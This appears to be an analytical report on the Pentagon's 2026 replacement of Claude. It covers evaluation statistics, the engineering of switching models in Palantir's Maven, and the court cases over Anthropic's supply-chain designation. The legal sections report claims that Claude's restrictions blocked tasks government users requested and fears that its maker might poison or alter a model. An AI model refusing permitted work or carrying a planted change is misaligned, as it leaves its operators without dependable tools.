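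The mild resistance doesn't show that the alternatives were as good as Claude, because users who know that Claude is going away have little reason to object to trying something else. Pentagon staff and contractors had sounded much less willing to switch in Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude*, published on March 19, 2026. One IT contractor called Claude "the best" and said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. But an official said that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

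It is also unknown whether Claude was in the test. Without Claude, the Pentagon could have compared the candidates with one another but not measured what it would lose by switching.

### What 25 opinions can show

A hypothetical result shows how much a test of this size can establish about power users in general. Suppose that 15 of the 25 users, or 60 percent, preferred model A to model B.

The Wilson method, a standard formula for small samples, moves the observed 60 percent slightly toward an even split, to 58.7 percent. A margin of 17.9 points on either side gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 41 to 77 percent. Because that range includes 50 percent, the test does not show which model most users would prefer.

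| Users who prefer model A | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| 15 of 25 | 60% | 41% to 77% |
| 18 of 25 | 72% | 52% to 86% |
| 150 of 250 | 60% | 54% to 66% |

With 25 users, at least 18 would have to choose model A for the whole interval to lie above half. The official also said different models might suit different situations. To learn that from user preferences, the Pentagon would have to divide its 25 users into smaller groups, and a 3–2 vote within one command would be almost no evidence of which model suits it better.

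These intervals assume that the Pentagon picked its users at random, which it did not. People who already use AI heavily will probably get more out of any model than a typical officer would, and many of them had presumably spent months learning to work with Claude.

A group of 25 is still large enough for some purposes. The Pentagon wanted several suppliers and did not need to pick just one, so it may mainly have wanted to know whether any candidate was unusable. If one user in ten would run into a particular problem, there is about a 93 percent chance that at least one person in a random group of 25 will.

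Testing outside Maven also made sense during a war, because users could experiment without disturbing a system that was supporting operations. But the software around a model affects how useful it is, so a model that did well on the test platform could be more or less useful once Palantir had connected it to Maven's maps and data. A U.S. official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, where users could not build agents or connect a model to an inbox.

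### Whether prompts carry over

People who use one model for months learn how to word requests for it. If the power users reused their Claude prompts, the test partly measured how well other models handled prompts written for Claude. Rewriting the prompts for each model removes that disadvantage, but then the result depends on how much effort went into each rewrite.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the prompts can reverse a ranking of models. The researchers gave eight models the same one-sentence instruction for solving 559 chess puzzles, then used software to search for a better prompt for each model. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26 percent of the puzzles with the shared instruction, behind two models that each solved about 32 percent. With its best type of prompt,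 it solved 34 percent and overtook both, because tuning barely helped them.

A prompt tuned for Flash Lite made five of the seven other models perform worse. But across all the pairings that Lesort and colleagues tried, a prompt tuned for one model helped another in 31 cases and hurt it in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found less benefit when models judged whether one statement follows from another. Prompts tuned for a different model mostly made no difference or lowered accuracy, which fell by 1.4 percent on average.

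Other research is more encouraging for an organization that has to switch models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that prompts shortened for one model usually worked on others, although one shortened prompt failed on all five other models.

In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe the closest commercial parallel to the Pentagon's problem. Their company, Verint, had to replace an old Claude model in a service that answers questions for call-center staff. They tested the original prompt against five rewritten versions on one replacement, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and none was clearly better. But they had already rejected two OpenAI models that could not consistently produce answers in the format their software required, so how well a prompt carries over can depend on the replacement model.

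Users also have to adapt to a new model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture with an older or a newer image generator. The newer one gave better results, but only about half of the gain came from the model, and the rest came from people changing their prompts as they saw what it could do. These were image models from 2023, so the split may not apply to intelligence summaries. Still, the result suggests that people who had just moved from Claude would tend to underrate its replacements at first.

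This research supports the official's statement that varying the prompts helped. It also means that a ranking from the test would be hard to interpret unless the Pentagon said who adapted the prompts and how long they spent on each model.

### Why preference is not accuracy

Users can judge whether a model is quick, clear and easy to work with, but they are less able to judge whether its summary of 50 reports is right, because they would have to read the reports. They may prefer a well-written summary with one invented detail to a clumsy one that is correct.

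Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told Scientific American she worried that the switch could slightly raise the risk of automation bias at first. People would look for the mistakes Claude used to make, while the new model made different ones. The power users had the most experience with Claude's mistakes, so this could affect them most.

A particular danger is that a model will guess when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the firm calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, and calls this the hallucination rate.

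Suppose two models each know 60 of 100 answers. One guesses on 60 percent of the remaining 40 questions and the other on 10 percent. If every guess is wrong, the first gives 24 wrong answers and the second 4, despite knowing equally many answers. A user who rarely checks the answers might well prefer the first, because it answers more often.

Around the time of the Pentagon's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 57 percent, while a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 percent. Which model was better for an analyst would have depended on how much worse a wrong answer was than no answer. A low hallucination rate does not by itself make a model useful, because a model can achieve one by declining most questions. In a later set of results from Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

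The newest models still guess often, but at widely different rates. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answers more factual questions correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but at maximum effort it guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October, Artificial Analysis had measured rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

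These figures are for commercial models answering general questions. The versions on classified networks may behave differently, especially when the user supplies a document containing the answer. But differences this large are a good reason to measure guessing directly, which a user survey cannot do.

### What a stronger test would add

A better test would start with tasks that have known answers. Old intelligence reports could work if later events or a careful review had established what was true. Several experts would grade the models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. Blind grading matters more than usual here because the department had publicly condemned one supplier and the participants knew it.

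Verint's evaluation had some of these features. Three people graded 146 answers together, without seeing the automated graders' scores. On the company's own questions, even the best automated grader accepted about 38 percent of the wrong answers as correct. Casey and colleagues also counted "I don't know" separately from wrong answers, because their company considered an honest refusal less harmful than a confident mistake.

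The test would also need to run each task many times. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave three successive OpenAI models 900 questions and instructions, 50 times each. The average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3 percent of those tasks, with a success rate at least 20 points lower. A military command that depends on a task in that 8.3 percent would be worse off after the upgrade, despite the higher average. Repeated runs would also test the contractor's complaint that Grok answered the same query inconsistently.

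Testers need to count serious errors separately, because a model that misspells ten names is less dangerous than one that places a school on the wrong side of a road. Detecting serious errors also takes many more tasks. If a model makes a serious error in 1 percent of tasks, a test of 25 tasks has a 78 percent chance of finding none. The Pentagon would need about 300 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

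The Pentagon may have done some comparisons of the replacement models in private. The models may have gone through the same kind of evaluation as each new Claude model did before its approval. The Pentagon has not published any results, so outsiders cannot tell whether accuracy influenced its choice.

### Michael's verdict

Michael gave the department's most direct comparison on September 10. According to Vincent, he told reporters that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He added that each model had different strengths depending on the mission. He did not say how many users he was describing, which versions they had used or how their opinions were collected.

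Michael had also led the break with Anthropic, so he had an obvious interest in showing that the replacement was an improvement. *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026) described him as leading the "war against Anthropic" and reported that he had accused Amodei of having a "God complex".

Michael could still be right about what the users thought. The official who told Axios in February that Anthropic's rivals were "just behind" was describing older models, and OpenAI had released several new ones by September. Michael had predicted in May that every month or two rivals would offer capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's best models.

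Public tests of commercial models do not show that OpenAI had a large lead when he spoke. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published a week earlier, put OpenAI's new model five points below Claude Fable 5.1 on the firm's general index. On AA-Omniscience, which subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude scored 43.

Maven users, however, were probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude they had last used in the spring or early summer, since by Michael's account all the work in Maven had moved off Claude months before. If so, their preference may reflect several months of general progress in AI rather than an advantage for OpenAI. Because of the removal order, they probably couldn't try a newer Claude in Maven to find out.

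## What had to be rebuilt, and how was work kept going?

Replacing the model was easier and faster than reworking everything people had fitted to Claude, including stored prompts, automated tasks and their sense of when to double-check an answer. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, its software for viewing intelligence and planning operations. The military kept using Claude in the war against Iran while engineers prepared other models. The public record contains little about how the engineers made the change.

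Accounts of how hard it is to replace Claude seem to conflict. In March a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping out a model was simple, and the magazine said it would take minutes. According to 吳, a former defense official later told the BBC that such systems are not plug-and-play and that removing one after integrating it is painful. Lauren Kahn, another former official, also expected the process to be slow, partly because of the security approvals.

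These accounts can all be right, because the source close to Palantir was describing the model, a set of files that other software calls, while the former officials were describing the work attached to it. Scientific American wrote that the hardest part begins once the model is gone, and that staff have to detach each integration separately.

### What surrounds a model

Claude's main task was reportedly sifting through intelligence reports. A hypothetical tool for this work might read 200 field reports a day and turn each one into a database record with a date, a place and the name of a military unit.

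Connection software sends each report to the model and returns the answer. AI companies use different formats for these requests, and their models accept different amounts of text at once. An engineer can often rewrite the connection software in a day or two, and an integrator such as Palantir may already have a version for each supplier. If the new model accepts less text, someone has to decide how to split the longest reports.

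The tool sends each report to the model with a stored prompt, a set of instructions that a developer wrote once and the tool reuses. Developers tend to add small corrections to these prompts over time. If Claude kept confusing the date of an event with the date of the report, a developer would have added a sentence about it. That sentence may be useless or even harmful with another model, and the developer who wrote it may have left. Many prompts work on a new model unchanged, but a team has to try each one to find out.

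Some tools also let the model look things up. The model writes a request, such as a search for earlier reports about the same bridge, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the results. A new model may word these requests differently, search too often or choose the wrong database. These errors matter most for agents, because they work in many steps. Suppose a task takes an agent ten steps and the old model gets each one right 98 percent of the time. If errors at one step don't affect the chance of errors at the next, the agent finishes about 82 percent of its tasks without a mistake. With a new model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time, that falls to about 60 percent.

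The new model's answers must also be in the right format. The database needs a date as year, month and day. If the model writes "early on March 4", the database may reject the record, which someone will notice, or the software may guess the year without anyone noticing. Verint, the call-center software company, rejected two OpenAI models because of this sort of unreliability.

A careful team keeps a set of tests made from old reports, with answers that people have checked. Running them on the new model is the quickest way to find out what has broken. But developers often add a test after something goes wrong, so tests collected while the team used Claude include many of the reports Claude got wrong. A new model can pass all of them and still fail on reports that Claude handled correctly.

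User training is a bigger job, if only because there are so many users. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 people used Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Not all of them use its language-model functions. If half did, one hour of training for each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's full-time work. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Air Force Times, quotes an IT contractor who said the department's career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

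Written procedures are easy to overlook when a model is replaced. A headquarters might let one analyst approve routine summaries but require two for anything about a target, because Claude had rarely made mistakes in the routine ones. That rule stays in force after the switch, although nobody yet knows whether the new model's routine summaries are reliable enough for a single reviewer.

### Equal scores, more mistakes

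A switch may do harm even when the new model is as good as the old one. Suppose that in the invented tool each model reads 188 of the 200 reports correctly, or 94 percent, but the two models misread different reports.

The old model's 12 errors are mostly mixed-up dates. The analysts have seen this for months, so they check the date first and catch 9 of the 12. The new model handles dates well but sometimes merges two units with similar names. The analysts still check the date first, so they catch only 3 of its 12 errors, mostly by luck.

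| In 200 reports | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Read correctly | 188 | 188 |
| Errors | 12 | 12 |
| Errors the analysts catch | 9 | 3 |
| Errors left in the database | 3 | 9 |

The database now takes in nine false records a day, up from three, although the analysts are working as hard as before. They catch only a quarter of the new model's errors. At that rate, the new model would have to read at least 196 of the 200 daily reports correctly to keep the database no worse than it was. A model that read 194 correctly would make half as many errors as the old one, but more false records would still enter the database than before, at least at first.

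This is the danger behind Kahn's warning about automation bias. The analysts in the example are careful, but over time they have come to trust the parts of a record that the old model got right, and they extend that trust to a new model that hasn't been shown to be as reliable. Kahn expected only a slight added risk, which the example exaggerates for clarity.

The effect should fade as people learn the new model's typical errors. If the analysts get back to catching nine errors out of twelve, the database will be as good as it was. But they can learn only from errors that someone discovers, and a false record of a unit's position may go undiscovered for months, or forever.

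A switch could also make people more careful. Someone who resents losing Claude has a reason to look for faults in its replacement, and the contractor who complained about Grok's inconsistency probably did not accept its answers without checking them. The department has published no figures on how many errors Maven's users catch, so it is unclear which tendency is stronger among them.

### Palantir's part

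Maven's tools all reach language models through Palantir's AI Platform, so engineers can connect a new model there and make it available to every tool. This is probably what the source close to Palantir meant by a simple swap.

The prompts are more scattered, because Maven's users can build their own small functions that call a model. Palantir could change a function's connection to the model, but the person who built the function was the one who knew what a good answer looked like.

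According to CSIS, Palantir's commercial customers can pick a model for each task from a Model Catalog, and the company has described its software as model-agnostic, meaning that it works with models from many suppliers. But few models were available on classified networks. Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026) reports that chief executive Alex Karp said on March 12 that Palantir had built its products to work with Anthropic's models and would probably add other companies' models later.

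That is an odd remark from the head of a company with a model-agnostic product. Karp was most likely thinking of the government version. But Palantir had been an early user of OpenAI's models in Microsoft's classified clouds a year before the dispute, so it had some experience with a second supplier even in classified work. Most likely, Palantir could connect other models, but neither it nor the department had done the work of making Maven's functions run well on them. Michael explained the delay in much the same way, saying that classified systems take a lot of work to integrate with, so "it wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models that easily".

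On March 4, Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cited a source as saying that Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software. Reuters could not determine how long that would take, and Palantir declined to comment. The removal order also covered Claude Code, so Palantir's engineers may have had to repair the workflows that developers had built with the tool, and to do so without it.

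Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS on October 11 that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's models with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He said the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron.

Sankar had an incentive to describe the change as painless. His company had carried out much of it, and he told CBS that the ability to choose and switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. In a later interview, he said that Palantir had been "stuck in the middle" of the dispute and had since put a lot of work into letting customers swap models safely (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic*). If swapping models safely still needed a lot of work after February, Maven was less ready for a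 change of model than the word "model-agnostic" suggests.

Sankar also said that the people who build an AI application choose its model. This weakens the argument that having several models makes people more careful. An analyst using someone else's application may not know which model it runs on or when the builder last switched models. That analyst can't compare models and has to discover a new set of mistakes after each change.

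Neither Palantir nor the department has said who paid for the rebuilding. Palantir may have treated the work as ordinary upkeep of its product, or it may have charged the department. Reuters called the task "potentially costly" and reported that Palantir's Maven contracts with the department and other national security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion. CSIS reports a 2027 budget request of $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system called the Joint Fires Network, so even a large bill could be hard for an outsider to spot.

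### Amazon's part

Amazon had helped run Claude for Palantir's government customers. During a switch, a host like Amazon has to load the new model's files, reserve enough computing power for it and keep it running when many people send requests at once. It also needs capacity for the old model until the switch is finished. A company using a public cloud can rent extra servers for a few months, but a classified cloud has a fixed set of machines in guarded buildings, so the two models may have to compete with other work for the same chips.

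The Pentagon could also get a replacement through Amazon, since OpenAI had agreed in March to sell its models for classified work through Amazon's cloud. The German technology site heise judged in *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* that OpenAI's models were probably among those the Pentagon was preparing, though it noted that Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, had not mentioned ChatGPT.

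If Palantir took OpenAI's models from Amazon, it could have kept the same host and changed only the model. Taking them from Microsoft would have meant sending Maven's requests to a different company's cloud, with more connections to set up and check. No one has publicly described what Amazon did when Maven moved off Claude.

### How to switch without stopping work

The safest method is to run both models side by side for a while. The tool sends every report to both models but continues to show users only the old model's answers, and a small team studies the cases where the answers differ.

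In the 200-report example, the two models fail on different reports, so they disagree on 24. The team can find every error either model made by reading only those 24, and it learns what kinds of mistakes the new model makes before any analyst depends on it. The method is weaker when the models share mistakes. If both misread the same four reports in the same way, they disagree on only 16, and the four shared errors enter the database unnoticed.

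An organization can also move its least critical tasks first. If the new model cuts off long documents, the organization can find out from a bad summary of a staff meeting, which does little harm. But success on these tasks is limited evidence of how the model will do on harder ones. It may summarize meetings well and still confuse two villages with similar names in a report on an air strike.

The last precaution is to leave the old model, its prompts and its connection in place until the new one has worked for some weeks, so that engineers can switch back by changing a setting. This takes storage, computing power and some upkeep. It also requires permission to keep running the old model, and the Pentagon had ordered that permission to end.

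Replacing a model is also easier if people stop building new workflows on the old one, because each new workflow has to be moved too. But a technologist at the Pentagon told Air Force Times that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows.

### What the Pentagon did during the Iran war

Both sides had wanted to avoid a sudden cutoff. Two weeks before the break, a senior official told Axios that the department would need "an orderly replacement" if it decided to drop Anthropic. In early March, Amodei said that Anthropic and the department had discussed a "smooth transition". O'Brien and Toropin report that he did not want troops to lose important tools during major combat.

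The six-month phase-out allowed the Pentagon to keep using Claude while replacements were brought in, and Claude was still in use when the war began. In mid-March, Stanley estimated that it would take more than a month just to start moving the Iran operations off Anthropic's products, Bloomberg Government reported. This was the first official indication of how long Claude would remain in use.

Some reports changed the meaning of the estimate. heise wrote that replacing the products would take more than a month, which sounds like the time needed to finish. Bloomberg's version is closer to the source and much less optimistic, because it doesn't say when the work would be finished. If Stanley was right, the move could not have begun before the second half of April, about seven weeks into the war.

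Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security and had helped the military adopt AI chatbots, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon made most of the change in about six months, probably because OpenAI and Google already had approved clouds to work from. But in March, Michael said that some of Anthropic's competitors still had to get their infrastructure ready for classified work, according to SecurityWeek.

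The department kept using Claude while it prepared replacements, but it is less clear whether it ran the old and new models side by side on the same live tasks. The 25-user test does not settle this, because it took place outside Maven. Grok was in use in Maven by June, and Claude may still have been there too, since Michael said in September only that Maven had switched "months ago". No official has described giving both models the same work and comparing their answers.

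The order of the move seems to reverse the usual advice. The March memo told officials to begin with the systems that supported critical missions, and according to Michael, Maven switched well before the rest of the classified work. That order made sense if the greater danger was that Anthropic would cut off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. If an unfamiliar model was more likely to cause harm, the department exposed its most important work to that risk first. The government's later concession that Claude was no riskier than comparable models supports the second view. The department may still have moved Maven's less sensitive tasks first, since no public source describes the order within Maven.

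Some people planned for a possible return to Claude, mainly because they expected the dispute to end. In March, officials and contractors told Air Force Times they were weighing a quick move to OpenAI, Google or xAI against a removal they could easily reverse if the Pentagon reinstated Anthropic. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to move slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. For the Pentagon's own systems, this option was temporary, because using Claude after the deadline would have required an exemption.

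Michael wanted several models. Ma reported that he said "I need redundancy" on a podcast in March. With more than one supplier, the Pentagon can replace a failing model with another current one. This is better than depending on a single company, but a spare model is useful in an emergency only if someone has already adapted the prompts to it, run the tests on it and shown people what it gets wrong. Keeping two models ready for the same task means doing much of that work twice, and repeating it when either model changes.

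People did some of the work by hand where no replacement was ready. An official told Air Force Times in March that staff were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel for jobs they had previously given to Claude, including searches of large datasets. This counts against Sankar's claim that the change had no operational impact, although he may have meant only Maven. The official did not say which tasks or offices were affected.

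Going back to the older programs would also have been hard. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military once used to analyze data. Stanley said in March that people had previously moved detections from one system to another by hand. Maven's map, image recognition and list of available weapons all run on other software, so they could keep working without Claude. Users could stay in Maven and read the reports themselves, but they would lose the time Claude had been saving them.

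## Did the court rulings stop the removal?

The court rulings did not stop the removal. Anthropic won in California in March and August 2026, but neither ruling required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. In Washington, an appeals court refused to suspend a second designation, then upheld it on September 25, four days before the removal deadline.

### Why there were two cases

In early March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The older one, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, arose from concern in Congress in 2010 that a global technology industry left the department's networks open to attack. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gave agencies across the government a similar power in section 4713 of Title 41.

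| | Older law (§ 3252) | 2018 law (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the department may exclude | Suppliers of technology for national security systems | Suppliers of information technology more generally |
| Warning to the supplier | None required by the law itself | Notice and 30 days to respond, with a delay allowed in urgent cases |
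| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the appeals court in Washington |

National security systems include those used in intelligence, military command and weapons, but not ordinary payroll systems. Both laws require the secretary to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Anthropic challenged the first designation in San Francisco, where it also challenged Trump's order and sued the agencies that had followed it. According to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, and a company must file within 60 days of the notice. Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9. It needed to win both cases, because either designation alone could keep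 it out of the department's classified systems.

### The March injunction

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, who was hearing the San Francisco case, issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the older law, and restored everyone's legal position as of the morning of February 27.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic's products or prevent it from lawfully moving to other AI companies.

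The injunction had more effect outside the Pentagon than inside it. Civilian agencies restored Claude, and defense contractors no longer had to worry that selling to Anthropic would itself break an order. The Pentagon reissued its removal memo without calling Anthropic an unacceptable risk, and continued removing Claude.

The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction. It probably saw little need for one, since the injunction did not stop the removal. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

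### The April refusal

In Washington, Anthropic asked the court to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused on April 8. In their order in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), they based the refusal on a comparison of the harm each side would suffer. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not say whether the designation was legal.

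The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. But they saw this as a limited risk to one company and quoted Amodei's statement that the designation would not affect the vast majority of its customers. They also mentioned evidence that the dispute had helped Anthropic's business, including its rise in the App Store.

Of the factors favoring the government, the judges gave the most weight to the war with Iran. They wrote that a suspension would tie the armed forces to "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during the fighting. They added that Anthropic and the department had recently disagreed about whether the existing terms allowed certain military uses, that the department relied on Anthropic for updates, and that Amodei had publicly accused the department of lying.

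The judges' argument about the war is weaker than it first appears, because the military was using Claude in that war by choice and had given itself months to stop. Lin's injunction had already blocked a designation without requiring anyone to buy the product. The judges' point about contractors was stronger. Without the designation, a company such as Palantir might have gone on supplying Claude as part of a larger product, and the department would have needed another way to prevent it.

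The refusal left the department free to continue. By then, according to the order, the department had canceled its contracts with Anthropic, begun to remove Claude and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on its work. The cancellation is uncertain, because the government later argued in San Francisco that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated. Lin accepted this and attributed it to her injunction. The department may have canceled the contracts in March and then reversed itself.

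The judges agreed to hear the case quickly and set the hearing for May 19. They also told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them.

### The August ruling

Lin decided most of the San Francisco case on August 27, in a 59-page ruling. Lin found that the government's measures were unlawful retaliation for speech, that Anthropic had not received a fair hearing, and that the designation broke the older law. The government's only written justification for the measures was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, dated March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced them.

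To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

Lin relied heavily on the government's statements. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The department had worked with Anthropic for two years under the same two limits on Claude's use, praised the model and given the company a top secret clearance. It raised a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public.

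The government replied that the real cause was Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, and that the result would have been the same if Anthropic had refused silently. The argument is serious because Hegseth had set a deadline for accepting the term and acted when it passed. But government lawyers also told the court that the department feared secret changes to Claude regardless of the department's contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have spared Anthropic the measures. She also pointed out that a disagreement over a military contract could not explain a ban at every federal agency.

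On fairness, Lin found that Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. The government cited national security but gave no reason why it could not have waited for Anthropic's response. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, in which the court said the government should have let the Chinese company Hesai respond before labeling it a Chinese military company.

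She read the older law's definition as covering covert acts by an enemy, such as planting malicious code, and not openly stated contract terms. The department had also skipped steps that the law and its own rules require. Hegseth told Congress that nothing less intrusive would work but did not say which alternatives he had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

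Michael also weakened the government's case by continuing to negotiate. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found that hard to reconcile with a memo from two days earlier that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

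Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that the department has to be able to demand more from a supplier it depends on. That is a good reason to choose a different supplier, and Lin never said the department could not do so.

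Her ruling did not affect the removal. She set aside the designation under the older law and refused the government's request for a seven-day delay, but she wrote that the department could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. The ruling also came late, on the last day of Hegseth's original six-month period, 33 days before the September 29 deadline. By then, according to Michael, Maven had already moved off Claude.

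### The September ruling

At the May hearing in Washington, Katsas and Rao had both doubted that the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

On September 25 they formed the majority that upheld the designation. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a risk covered by the 2018 law. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his opinion starts from the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use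 in an ongoing military operation. The majority therefore thought it reasonable to fear that the model might fail at a critical moment.

The majority rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. It held that the president and the secretary, not judges, must decide how to weigh the risks of using a new technology against those of restricting it.

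Henderson dissented over the meaning of the law. According to the case summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply-chain risk. The sentence is almost certainly missing a "not", because the majority held that Anthropic did fall within the definition, and Henderson had criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

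If Henderson is right, the designation is invalid however risky Claude was, because Congress did not give the secretary power over this kind of risk. A court would then have no reason to defer to the secretary's judgment about the danger. The majority thought the law did cover a supplier whose model might refuse a task, and that conclusion left it little else to review.

The wording of the 2018 law partly supports each side. It covers a person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt its use, and a company that trains a model to refuse certain orders arguably does that. But the same sentence also lists sabotage, malicious functions and the theft of data, all of which are hostile acts. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words point to different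 threats.

Henderson had joined the April order without a recorded dissent, but in April the judges were deciding only which side would suffer more while they considered the case.

### How two courts could disagree

Both courts had Michael's memo but reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary". The other court applied the 2018 law, which uses the phrase "any person", and that can include an American company with no hostile purpose. Both courts could be right about the definition in the law each applied.

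The two courts were also reviewing different measures. Lin was considering a government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with the company, both of which came with angry public statements. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only a decision about the department's own supply chain, which looks much more like an ordinary dispute with a supplier.

The disagreement about the facts is harder to reconcile. Lin found that Amodei had told the department before it acted that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation the two sides had argued over. The majority treated the same episode as a reason for concern. Lin discussed only one of the refusals, by the commercial model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that refusal is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in combat.

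The government argued differently in each case about the risk that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude. On March 17, Michael told the San Francisco court that the company was reasonably likely to do this before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government was arguing that Anthropic might poison a future version.

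Lin rejected this argument because any supplier could do the same, and the government had shown no particular reason to suspect Anthropic. The majority in Washington did not need to believe that Anthropic would sabotage anything. A model can fail a commander because of restrictions that its maker has openly described, even if the maker never changes the model again. This is the most convincing part of the majority's reasoning, but it would apply to any AI model with safety training, including the ones that replaced Claude.

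Michael also gave the court some evidence that Anthropic wanted a say during operations. He said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably find that unacceptable. Lin saw the proposal as an offer to make the limits more flexible, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

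### Why a customer may stop buying

Suppose a city hospital buys bread from a baker who refuses to deliver on Sundays. The hospital can switch to another baker without proving that this one did anything wrong. But it cannot declare his bread poisonous without evidence, or tell every other city office and supplier to avoid him because he complained to a newspaper.

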